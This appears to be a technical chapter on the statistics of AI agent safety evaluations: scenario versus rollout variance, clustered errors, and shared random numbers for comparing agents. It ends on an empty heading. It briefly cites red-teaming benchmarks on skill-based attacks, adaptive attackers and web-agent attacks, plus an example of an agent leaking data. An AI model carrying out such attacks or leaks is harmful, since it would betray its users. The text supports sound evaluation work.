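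*HarnessRisk* (2026) runs 128 scenarios with three sampling seeds each, for up to 384 rollouts per configuration. These seeds change the model's choices but not the starting environment, unlike the seeds Xu and colleagues used for their delivery robot. *HarnessRisk* reports the standard deviation of the three seeds' scores and warns that this is not the standard error of their mean, which would be smaller. It also discards rollouts ended by a provider outage, which could otherwise be counted as safe refusals.

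The best evidence that agent safety results are stable from run to run comes from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests whether agents fall for attacks hidden in skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. *SkillSafetyBench* ran 60 of its 155 scenarios three times for one configuration. The overall rate of successful attacks stayed fairly stable, and in 27 of 30 risk categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. But each category had only two scenarios on average, so a change of one can move a category's rate by 50 percentage points. The repeats therefore support the overall rate but provide little evidence about which kinds of attack succeed.

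In *BLINDSPOT*, additional runs exposed new failures in every model. The attacker is also a language model and writes each message in response to the agent's last one, so two runs of a scenario can contain different attacks. This works for estimating how often the agent fails against such an attacker, but the variation between runs comes from both the attacker and the agent.

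## Estimating variance when rollouts are related

Five fresh rollouts of one scenario give less information about an agent's overall failure rate than one rollout of each of five scenarios, because the repeated rollouts all depend on how dangerous that scenario is. The simple standard error formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), treats both sets as five independent observations. To get the standard error right, an evaluator has to separate variation between scenarios from variation between rollouts of the same scenario.

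### Between-scenario and within-scenario variance

Suppose an evaluator draws m scenarios at random from a large class and runs each one R times. Scenario i has failure rate pᵢ. The share of its rollouts that fail differs from pᵢ by chance, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R. The failure rates also differ from one scenario to another. Call the variance of pᵢ across the class b, the between-scenario variance, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) w, the within-scenario variance. The observed share for one randomly drawn scenario then has variance b + w/R. Averaging over m independently drawn scenarios divides this by m:

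variance of the estimated failure rate = (b + w/R)/m

Extra rollouts reduce only the part that comes from w, while extra scenarios reduce both parts.

In the earlier example, one scenario in ten fails with probability 0.2 and the others never fail. The between-scenario variance is 0.1 × 0.2² − 0.02² = 0.0036, and the within-scenario variance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. With one rollout of each of 100 scenarios, the standard error is √((0.0036 + 0.016)/100) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

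If the claim covers only the 100 scenarios on the list, the choice of scenarios adds no sampling error. The variance then has no between-scenario term, and only w/(mR) remains.

| Rollouts per scenario | Standard error, scenarios as a sample | Standard error, scenarios as a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 points | 1.26 points |
| 5 | 0.82 points | 0.57 points |
| 20 | 0.66 points | 0.28 points |
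| No limit | 0.60 points | 0 |

### When the scenarios are a sample

If a developer wants to know whether a patch fixed 30 recorded incidents, the list of scenarios is fixed, because the claim is only about those incidents. But a claim that an agent rarely leaks data at work also covers many situations that nobody tested, so its standard error has to include the variation from the choice of scenarios.

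In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) takes a similar view of tests of skill. Looking only at the variation between repeated answers is appropriate for a test like a driving theory exam with published questions, but most evaluations aim to measure an ability that extends beyond their questions. Wang also points out that rerunning the same questions can never reveal the error that comes from choosing them. An agent that always gives the same answers would score the same in every run, but a different set of equally good questions could change that score by several points.

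However, few evaluators draw scenarios at random from a defined class; they usually write them by hand or adapt an existing benchmark. The formula assumes a random sample, so its standard error leaves out any bias in what the writers thought to test, as well as the effect of settings that stay the same throughout. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates sources of error that shrink with averaging, such as variation across items and repeated runs, from fixed choices such as temperature and scoring method. A thousand more rollouts at temperature 1 would not show what happens at temperature 0.5, so the paper recommends reporting how the result changes with such choices.

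### What an extra rollout is worth

The intraclass correlation, r, is the correlation between the outcomes of two rollouts of the same scenario. It equals the between-scenario share of the total variance:

r = b/(b + w)

In the example, r is 0.0036/0.0196, or 0.18. A rollout of a randomly chosen scenario fails 2% of the time, but if one rollout of a scenario has failed, the scenario must be a risky one, so the next rollout fails 20% of the time.

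The design effect is the factor by which this correlation, r, increases the variance of an average over that of the same number of unrelated rollouts. For R rollouts per scenario, it is 1 + (R − 1)r. The effective number of rollouts is the actual number divided by the design effect. With five rollouts per scenario and r of about 0.18, the design effect is about 1.73, so 500 independent rollouts of the 100 scenarios estimate the average about as precisely as 288 rollouts that each use a new scenario.

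If a response cache supplies passes two to five, r is 1 and the design effect is 5, so the 500 rollouts give only as much information as 100 independent ones. The simple formula divides the total variance by 500 and gives a standard error of 0.63 points. The true standard error is 1.4 points, larger by a factor of √5 (about 2.2).

As R grows, the effective number of rollouts per scenario approaches but never exceeds 1/r. Mustahsan and colleagues measured r by running agents 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. On GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, r ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across agents and difficulty levels. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents, r ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of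 two prompts. Under the more detailed prompt, the median r was 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most repeats added little.

| Case | r | Worth of five rollouts of one scenario | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-scenario example | 0.18 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o with search, hardest GAIA level | 0.30 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
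| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 0.50 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Programming problems, median model | 0.74 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Copies from a cache | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a small r matters when each scenario has many rollouts. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied errors in a store that the agent itself writes to, with ten runs on each of 36 facts. The correlation between runs on the same fact was only 0.077, but the design effect was 1.69. To detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power, a study would need 164 runs per group instead of 97.

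The same arithmetic applies to repeated judging. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A judge that rates a transcript wrongly once will probably do so again, so additional ratings mostly repeat the error.

Mustahsan and colleagues suggest treating an r of 0.75 or more as good reliability and one below 0.5 as poor. Using these thresholds is risky in a safety evaluation because r depends on how much the scenarios differ as well as on how consistent the agent is. An agent that behaves safely 98% of the time in every scenario has an r of zero. A response cache raises r to 1, so a fault in the harness would make the agent look perfectly reliable.

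### Rollouts that share an opening

When rollouts also share their first steps, because of a response cache or a saved point, part of the variance comes from those steps and the rest comes from what follows.

In the earlier example of the two folders, the failure rate is 0.4 after the agent opens the customer folder and 0 after it opens the summary, with equal probability. The variance from the opening is therefore 0.04, and the remaining variance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12. If a cache fixes the opening and the model samples K continuations, the average has variance

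0.04 + 0.12/K

Adding continuations reduces only the second term. The correlation between continuations is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25, so five continuations are equivalent to 2.5 independent rollouts, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than four. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives a similar calculation for reasoning that continues from a common starting point. At a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations are equivalent to about five independent rollouts.

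With m scenarios, G independently sampled openings per scenario and K continuations of each, the full formula is

b/m + (variance from openings)/(mG) + (variance after openings)/(mGK)

If G is 1, the first two terms have the same divisor, and an evaluator cannot separate them from the results alone. An evaluator who sees four leaks in five rollouts might conclude that the scenario is dangerous, when the danger comes from the one opening that the cache happened to store.

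Uneven branching reduces the effective sample size further. For groups of different sizes, *SIPO* (2026), which concerns training agents on branching rollouts, replaces R in the design effect with Σm²/N, where m is the size of each group and N is the total number of rollouts. If r is 0.25, 20 continuations split evenly among four openings are equivalent to 10 independent rollouts. If 17 of them follow one opening and the other three openings have one each, they are equivalent to about 4.5.

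This formula requires group sizes that do not depend on the outcomes. *SIPO* warns that sizes chosen during sampling need further checks. If a harness draws more continuations from openings that look dangerous, a plain average of all rollouts also overstates the failure rate, and correcting the standard error does not remove that bias.

Results from agents that interact can be related in the same way. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), each run contains eight agents, so the design effect is 1 + 7r. Each agent's result partly reflects what the other seven did, so a hundred runs do not provide 800 independent results.

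### One seed for every scenario

A shared seed links rollouts of different scenarios, so the group of related rollouts is a whole pass through the list. Suppose the outcomes of any two risky scenarios have correlation q because they use the same random numbers. For the fixed list of 100 scenarios, ten of them risky, the estimate's variance is then 1 + 9q times what it would be with separate seeds. At q = 0.05, the standard error after one pass rises from 1.26 to 1.52 points. At q = 1, the extreme case described earlier, it is 4 points.

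The problem becomes relatively larger with a longer list of scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios, 100 of them risky, the standard error is 0.40 points with separate seeds and 0.98 points with a shared seed and q = 0.05. Adding more scenarios of the same kind under that shared seed cannot reduce it below 0.89 points.

Designers of simulation experiments avoid shared random numbers for the same reason when they want to predict average outcomes over a range of settings. *Stochastic Kriging for Inadequate Simulation Models* (2018) notes that sharing them generally increases the error of these predictions, although the effect is more complicated when the simulation misrepresents reality. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) therefore simulates each setting independently.

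An evaluator can check for this correlation by running several passes with different seeds and comparing the variance of the pass averages with w/m, the value expected from independent rollouts. Five passes would reveal only a strong correlation, because a variance estimated from five numbers is imprecise.

### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can get a correct standard error for a sample of scenarios without knowing b, w or r. If every scenario has the same number of rollouts, the evaluator can average the outcomes within each scenario, take the standard deviation of the m averages and divide it by √m. The formula needs no separate term for the number of rollouts, because that number already affects how much the averages vary.

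Miller brought the general version, the clustered standard error, from the social sciences to language model evaluations in 2024. It allows groups of different sizes:

SE = √(Σ (sum of the deviations in each group)²)/N

A deviation is one outcome minus the overall average, and N is the total number of outcomes. Related deviations in a group add up before squaring, whereas unrelated ones partly cancel, so related outcomes produce a larger standard error. Miller applied the formula to groups of questions about the same text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. By that measure, the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions.

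Repeated rollouts of the same scenario form one group. If several scenarios are variants of one underlying task, as in AgentS4D, all rollouts of that task should form one group.

To measure the error in the simple calculation, Zhou and colleagues pooled five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about those 99 problems. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, while the correct widths were 18.2 for new problems and 4.1 for the same 99. In simulated data modelled on three of the systems, pooled intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true average for the wider class of problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

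The two calculations are easy to mix up. Mustahsan and colleagues' paper gives the pooled formula for the standard error. On the easiest GAIA level, where 53 questions had 64 trials each, that formula would give GPT-4o with search an interval of about ±1.4 points. The paper instead reports ±8.7 points, which matches the variation between the questions' averages. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about other, similar questions.

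*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that automates this. It reads a table with one row per result, and its `cluster_ci` function computes a bootstrap interval by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random with replacement, recalculating the average each time and measuring the spread. The library's ordinary intervals for yes-or-no outcomes assume independence, so the user has to choose the clustered function when the table contains repeats.

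Resampling the scenarios is enough. Some evaluators also resample the rollouts within each chosen scenario, which counts part of the within-scenario variance twice. This widened intervals by less than 5% on Zhou and colleagues' problems, because w was small, but it would widen them by about 17% in the 100-scenario example with five rollouts each.

Clustering by scenario also protects against a cache that the evaluator does not know about. If the five rollouts of each scenario are copies, every scenario average is 0 or 1. The standard deviation of these averages is about 0.14, and dividing by √100 gives the correct standard error of 1.4 points. This protection applies only to claims about a wider class of scenarios. For a fixed list, the evaluator has to estimate w from differences between rollouts of the same scenario. Copies are identical, so the estimate of w is zero and the interval has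 no width. Clustering also fails when a seed links different scenarios or when no failures are observed.

### Estimating the two components

With R independent rollouts per scenario, where R is at least 2, an evaluator can estimate b and w separately. If p̂ is the share of a scenario's rollouts that failed, the estimate of w is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1) across scenarios. The variance of p̂ across scenarios estimates b + w/R, so subtracting the estimate of w divided by R gives an estimate of b.

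Leaving out the subtraction makes scenarios look more different than they are, especially with few rollouts. Mustahsan and colleagues' published formula for the between-question variance omits it. For GPT-4o with search on the hardest GAIA level, their estimate of r falls from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64. The missing subtraction alone would produce a fall of roughly that size, though they attribute the fall to regression to the mean.

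Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, and their estimate of b was positive for all 16 models. The pilot needs to be larger when failures are rare. In the 100-scenario example, two passes produce four failures on average, and there is a 66% chance that no scenario fails twice. If none does, the estimate of b is zero or negative, which suggests that all scenarios are equally risky. An evaluator who believed this would spend the remaining budget repeating the same scenarios.

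A reader can sometimes recover w from published figures, because the standard deviation of the score across complete runs of a fixed list is √(w/m). *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent 32 times on 500 simulated shopping tasks. The average success rate was 66.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.09 points. These figures imply that w is about 0.06 and r is about 0.73. If the 500 tasks are a sample from a wider class, the standard error of a single run's score is about 2.1 points, roughly twice the published standard deviation.

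### More scenarios or more repeats?

If the evaluator has more scenarios than the budget can cover, running each selected scenario once gives the best estimate of the average failure rate. With n rollouts split evenly across m scenarios, the variance of the estimate is b/m + w/n, where b is the variance between scenarios and w is the variance within them. For a fixed n, this falls as m rises. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where b is five times w and the budget is 400 rollouts, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

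New scenarios usually cost something, though, because someone has to write each one, build its environment and test its scoring rule. Let a scenario cost c₁ and a rollout c₂. The budget is then m(c₁ + Rc₂). Substituting for m in the variance formula gives a quantity proportional to

(b + w/R)(c₁ + Rc₂)

This is smallest when

R = √((c₁/c₂) × (w/b))

In the example, w/b is 4.4. If a scenario costs ten times as much as a rollout, the best number of repeats is √44, or about 7. The table compares different numbers of repeats under a budget equal to the cost of 1,700 rollouts.

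| Rollouts per scenario | Scenarios | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 154 | 1.13 points |
| 3 | 130 | 390 | 0.83 points |
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 0.77 points |
| 20 | 56 | 1,120 | 0.89 points |

The exact number of runs per scenario matters little near the optimum, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough, but running each scenario only once is a serious mistake.

Zhou and colleagues derived the same formula for programming problems, but they advise using the budget on new problems. They found that repeating runs is worthwhile only when adding a problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs. In the safety example, the threshold is about a fifth of a rollout. The difference comes from w/b, which was about 0.3 for their models. An evaluator who followed their advice could therefore lose precision when failures are rare and unpredictable.

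The best R does not depend on the size of the budget, so a larger budget should go toward more scenarios with the same number of repeats. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) reports a related result: in simulations that draw outer scenarios and run inner replications of each, the best number of inner replications for estimating a variance stays constant as the number of scenarios grows.

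All of this concerns the average failure rate. An evaluator who wants to find out which scenarios can fail needs more repeats.

### Resampling from a stored pool

Researchers sometimes generate a large pool of rollouts once, draw many smaller samples from it and report how much the results vary. This saves compute, but the samples overlap, and if the pool is unrepresentative by chance, the error affects all of them.

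Ge and colleagues used a pool to measure Pass@128, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in 128 attempts. They generated 256 rollouts for each task, drew 128 of them at random and repeated the draw 32 times. On the shopping tasks, their trained agent scored 88.98% with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. They state that this figure is conditional on the stored rollouts.

Two such samples share 64 of their 128 rollouts on average. For an ordinary average, drawing half of a pool gives a standard deviation about 29% smaller than drawing new rollouts each time. The shortfall can differ for Pass@128. If a task has no success among its 256 stored attempts, it counts as unsolved in every sample, even if the agent would solve it once in 500 attempts. The reported 0.22 also excludes variation from the choice of tasks. Treating the 500 tasks as a sample would give a standard error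 of about 1.4 points, more than six times as large.

Resampling from a pool of rollouts gives a better estimate of variance when the samples are small compared with the pool. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, ran a language model that controls a simulated robot 50 times on each of 54 task variants. The score over all 2,700 rollouts was 34.59 out of 100. They then drew six rollouts per variant from the pool 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six recorded rollouts per variant scored 36.55, almost two points above the full-pool score.

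Drawing six of the 50 rollouts understates the standard deviation by only about 6%, so the range is close to what new sets of six would give. Drawing 40 would understate it by more than half, and, as Yuan and colleagues point out, drawing all 50 gives no spread. The full-pool score of 34.59 is still uncertain. The range for six rollouts implies a standard error of about 0.7 points for that score, even if the claim covers only those 54 variants.

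In the paper's headline comparison, an open-weight model with six rollouts per task and no depth sensor scored 31.39, compared with a published 28.97 for GPT-6 Astra in another harness. The pool comes from a different configuration, with depth information, but if the headline result varies about as much, its standard error is around two points and the 2.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

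### A running average that settles

A score plotted after each new rollout jumps around at first and then flattens. This happens with any average, because the hundredth rollout can change it by at most one percentage point. The flat line shows only that further rollouts in the same evaluation have little influence, so a new evaluation could still level off at a different score.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, measured how often attacks on web agents succeed, with 100 rollouts on each of nine websites. The running score became much steadier after about 75 rollouts per site. They caution that this steadiness does not establish reproducibility. They also repeated the full evaluation for one model, Qwen3-VL. The three independent runs gave success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points.

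At these rates, if the rollouts were independent, the average over nine sites would typically move by about 0.6 points between the 75th and the 100th rollout, and its standard error at the end would be about 1.1 points. The actual spread between runs was larger. Three runs are too few to rule out chance, but the test also chooses later attacks using earlier outcomes, so early luck can affect the rest of a run and widen the spread. The complete run is then the independent unit, and the evaluation of Qwen3-VL has three independent observations instead of 2,700.

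The repeats also weaken another result in the paper. Huang and colleagues compared the 14.6% with single runs of three reduced versions of their test, which scored 10.3%, 11.3% and 12.0%, and concluded that each missing component contributed to the full version's success. But the full version scored 12.1% and 11.0% when they ran it again. Distinguishing the components' effects from chance would require several independent runs of every version.

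## Sharing random numbers to compare two agents

Although using one seed for every scenario makes an estimated failure rate less reliable, giving two agents the same seeds can make the difference between them easier to measure. People who simulate factories and queues call this common random numbers. For example, an analyst comparing two layouts for a motor vehicle office simulates both with the same customers arriving at the same times. A busy day lengthens the waits under both layouts, so its effect mostly cancels when the analyst subtracts one average wait from the other. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, call the method probably the most widely used way to make such comparisons more efficient.

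### The variance of a difference

Suppose a developer updates an agent and wants to know whether the new version fails less often. Let X be 1 if the old version fails in a rollout and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the new version. The difference X − Y departs from its mean by X's deviation minus Y's deviation. Squaring this gives the two squared deviations minus twice their product, and averaging gives

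Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average product of X's and Y's deviations from their means. It is zero if the two outcomes are independent and positive if the versions tend to fail together. The failure rates determine Var(X) and Var(Y), so the evaluator can influence only the covariance.

With n independent pairs of rollouts, the estimated difference has variance Var(X − Y)/n. Each pair needs its own random numbers, since repeating both runs with the same seed reproduces the same pair.

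### Telling a 2% failure rate from 1%

Suppose the old version fails in 2% of rollouts and the new one in 1%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), using a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of rollouts per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(X − Y)/(difference in failure rates)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With independent rollouts, Var(X − Y) is 0.0196 + 0.0099, or 0.0295, and n is about 2,300 for each version.

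Shared random numbers help most when the old version fails whenever the new one does. Both then fail in 1% of pairs, and only the old version fails in another 1%. The covariance is 0.01 − 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0098, which reduces Var(X − Y) to 0.0099. About 780 pairs are enough, so the total falls from 4,600 rollouts to 1,560.

An exact calculation supports this figure even though failures are rare. If the two versions were equally safe, it would be surprising for the old version alone to fail in six pairs and the new version alone to fail in none (p = 0.03). In the best case, 780 pairs have a 79% chance of including at least six in which only the old version fails.

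The saving shrinks quickly if the failures overlap less:

| Share of the new version's failures that the old version shares | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| All | 780 |
| 90% | 930 |
| Half | 1,560 |
| 2% (independent outcomes) | 2,300 |
| None | 2,350 |

Sharing random numbers does not make the estimate of either version's failure rate more precise. The 95% interval for the old version runs from about 1% to 3% with 780 rollouts, compared with 1.4% to 2.6% with 2,300. A developer could therefore show that the update helped and still have too little evidence that either version's failure rate is below a fixed limit.

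### Pairing by scenario

Some of the covariance is available without shared random numbers, because two agents often find the same scenarios difficult. If each pair of rollouts uses a randomly drawn scenario, the covariance is the sum of two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = covariance of the two failure rates across scenarios + average covariance within a scenario

Running both agents on the same scenarios captures the part across scenarios. Shared random numbers can only add the part within scenarios.

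The value of each depends on why the agents fail. Suppose one scenario in ten is risky, and the old version fails in 20% of rollouts there and the new version in 10%. Most of the variation is then within scenarios. Alternatively, suppose the old version always fails in 2% of scenarios, the new version always fails in half of those, and neither ever fails elsewhere. The average failure rates are 2% and 1% in both cases, but the number of rollouts needed per version differs:

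| Design | Risky scenarios fail by chance | Scenarios always or never fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios for each version | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Same scenarios, separate random numbers | 2,000 | 780 |
| Same scenarios, same random numbers (best case) | 780 | 780 |

Evaluators should almost always pair by scenario, because it requires nothing extra and works for any two agents that can attempt the same tasks, including agents from different companies.

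The analysis has to use the pairing too. For each scenario, the evaluator subtracts one agent's result from the other's, averaging first if there are several rollouts, and then calculates the standard error from those differences. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows how much precision can be lost by ignoring the pairing. Sharma ran a simulated economy of 100 households under two tax policies, one of which included a universal basic income, with the same 22 seeds for each. The basic income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 when the 44 runs were treated as pairs, but −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, when they were treated as independent.

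### When shared numbers help a simulation

If two systems' results have equal variances and correlation ρ, r paired runs measure the difference between the systems as precisely as r/(1 − ρ) independent runs. Sharma measured correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. At a correlation of 0.92, the 44 paired runs were as precise as about 530 independent ones. Pairing doesn't help when the correlation is zero, and it makes the comparison less precise when the correlation is negative.

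A queue with one server shows why the correlation is often positive. Each customer leaves at

own service time + the later of own arrival and the previous customer's departure

A longer service time can delay later departures but never bring them forward, so a random number that lengthens a service in both versions of the queue cannot speed up departures in either. Glasserman and Yao proved that shared numbers reduce the variance for a class of systems with this property. In these systems, no event cancels a pending one, and the order in which a given set of events occurs does not affect which events can come next. They advise analysts to check what happens when events change order.

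A language agent can easily break both conditions. If it sends an email before checking the recipient, the task may end without the check. Reading a warning before deleting a file can prevent a failure that reading it afterwards cannot. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to agents, though shared numbers may still help in particular cases.

Sharing random numbers can also make a comparison less precise. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, simulated a typical inventory system and found that shared numbers made the results negatively correlated, which increased the variance of the difference.

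For example, suppose the old version of the agent that forwards a sales report leaks with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.1. The software gives each wording a segment of the line from 0 to 1 and picks the wording whose segment contains the shared random number. If the leaky wording comes last on the line for both versions, the old one leaks when the number is above 0.8 and the new one when it is above 0.9. Every leak by the new version is then also a leak by the old one, and the variance of the difference is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for independent draws. If the leaky wording instead comes first for the new version but last for the old one, the new version leaks when the number is below 0.1, so the two never leak together and the variance rises to 0.29. The possible harm is small for rare failures, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

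Running three or more agents on the same random numbers correlates all of their results. *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* (Kleijnen, 1988) handles this with a regression that allows a different covariance for each pair of systems.

### Random numbers that slip out of step

Two simulations that start from the same seed can soon end up using the same random numbers for different events. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of an epidemic model with a placebo vaccine. The model draws a random number to decide whether the vaccine protects each recipient. The placebo never works, so this draw has no effect on infection, but it uses up a number. The next draw, which might set the length of an illness, then gets a number that was used for something else in the run without the vaccine. As a result, the two epidemics develop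 differently even though the vaccine does nothing.

Each run is still a valid sample, and the average difference over many seeds is still correct. But the pairs lose much of the correlation that was supposed to make the comparison precise.

Using separate streams for different kinds of event reduces this problem, but an extra infection can still change the random numbers that all later infections receive. *Taming Randomness in Agent-Based Models using Common Random Numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate stream for each decision and a slot for each simulated person. Buffalo and colleagues calculate every random number directly from the seed and an identifier for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3". The event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it.

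The placebo also serves as a check, because if a change that should have no effect alters the results, the random numbers are out of sync. An evaluator could run this check on a language agent by comparing it with an identical copy. If the two share every random number and the software is deterministic, all their rollouts should match.

### Coupled token generation

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied common random numbers to the language model's own sampling. It used the Gumbel-max method, the same noise-based way of picking tokens as SGLang, and scored each token by the logarithm of its probability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) had used the same method to explore how a single model's text could have turned out differently. In coupled generation, two models receive the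 same noise value for the same token at the same position.

Suppose the sales-report agent chooses between a safe token and a leaky one. The old version, which leaks with probability 0.2, picks the leaky token if that token's noise exceeds the safe token's by more than ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The new version, which leaks with probability 0.1, picks it if the gap exceeds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. If the gap is 1.7, only the old version leaks, and if it is 2.5, both do. The new version never leaks unless the old one does, so coupling achieves the best case for this single choice.

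With more than two possible tokens, the paper proves lower variance only for one-token answers from sufficiently similar models. Its experiments suggest the gain can extend further. On multiple-choice computer science questions answered with a single letter, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples with shared random numbers for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models. Both models also answered the same questions in the comparison without shared random numbers, so these reductions are beyond what pairing by scenario provides.

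The gain disappeared when the models were very different. Among pairs of eight Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of pairs on the multiple-choice questions, 61% on maths problems with single-number answers, and 32% on programming problems, which had the longest answers.

Coupling doesn't change how often each model fails, only how often they fail together. It can, however, change a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts:

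| Model | Good answers, prompt 1 | Good answers, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70.0% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69.0% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Model A ranks last with independent sampling but first with coupling, because coupling turns many wins into ties. On the first prompt, with independent sampling, A beats B in 21% of comparisons and loses in 29%. With coupling, A never wins and loses in 8%. The gap is 8 points either way, so ranking the models by wins minus losses gives the same order under both methods. A safety evaluation in which a judge picks the safer of two transcripts should therefore report wins minus losses or compare the failure rates directly.

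The ranking also changed in an experiment with 500 chat questions and GPT-4o as the judge. A Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first under independent sampling, but the original alone ranked first under coupled sampling.

### Does the gain survive in agents?

Coupling requires both models to use the same list of tokens, because each noise value belongs to a token. Models from different developers usually split text differently. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting such models to work character by character, but warn that the approximations this requires might not preserve the models' relative performance. Coupling also requires access to next-token probabilities, which an outside evaluator may not have. Coupling is therefore most practical for a developer comparing two versions of its own model, such as before and after safety training.

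Long rollouts are a more serious obstacle. Suppose two coupled versions choose different tokens at one position in a thousand. They would write the same 500 tokens with probability 61%, but the same 5,000 tokens with probability below 1%. Even with identical models, repeated runs of Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents often diverged within the first few percent of tokens, and their scores still varied at temperature zero, where there is no random sampling. Coupling cannot remove that remaining variation because it only shares the random numbers used for sampling.

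After the two runs diverge, the models still receive the same noise, but it applies to different text. If one model adds a word, every later noise value affects a different part of its sentence. If one opens the customer folder and the other opens the summary, they no longer face the same decision.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in inferring what an agent would have done in another situation. In the paper's example, an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene a lion approaches, and option 2 is to face it. Noise that favours the token "2" therefore makes caution more likely in the first scene and recklessness more likely in the second. The paper's method compares the meaning of the actions, such as whether they are cautious, instead of the tokens. The example suggests that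 sharing token noise between two agents that have drifted into different situations could produce no correlation or even a negative one.

Sharing random numbers can still help somewhat if the agents make the decisive choice early. Suppose half of the pairs are still aligned at that point and the others behave independently. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate would then take about 1,550 pairs. If only one pair in ten is still aligned, it would take about 2,160, which is hardly better than independent sampling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested single answers without tool calls, so their savings of 40% and 75% are not a sound basis for planning an agent evaluation.

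### Sharing the environment's random numbers

Evaluators can also give both agents the same random events in the environment and let each model sample its text independently. This works even if the agents use different tokens or come from different companies. The earlier agent's search tool is down in one rollout in ten. The agent fails 50% of the time when the tool is down and 2% of the time otherwise, or 6.8% overall. Suppose an update lowers the two rates to 40% and 1%, or 4.9% overall. Detecting this difference takes about 2,400 rollouts per version if the two versions' outages are independent, but only about 1,660 if both versions face the same outages.

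The harness should attach each random event to something that exists in both rollouts. A search tool outage that lasts all of rollout 17 means the same thing for both agents, but a failure of the third tool call might interrupt a harmless search by one agent and a safety check by the other. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* uses a similar method to compare 12 interventions with doing nothing. It resets the random number generator before each intervention and synchronizes the random numbers at all corresponding points in paired runs.

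*ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memory, gives both sides of each comparison the same simulated world but does not fix the model's sampling, so rerunning a seed recreates the world but not the individual results. The study bases its claims on differences within seeds, using five seeds for most of its main comparisons and up to 11 for one pair. A 95% interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations of those differences on either side of their average with five seeds, and about 0.67 with 11.

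An evaluator who shares random numbers should plan for little or no benefit unless a pilot shows a clear correlation between the two agents' outcomes. With 780 pairs, the power to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate is 80% in the best case, but only about 37% if the outcomes are independent. A pilot of 100 pairs may be too small to measure the correlation, since it would contain only about two failures by the old version and one by the new.

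## How many clean rollouts bound a failure rate

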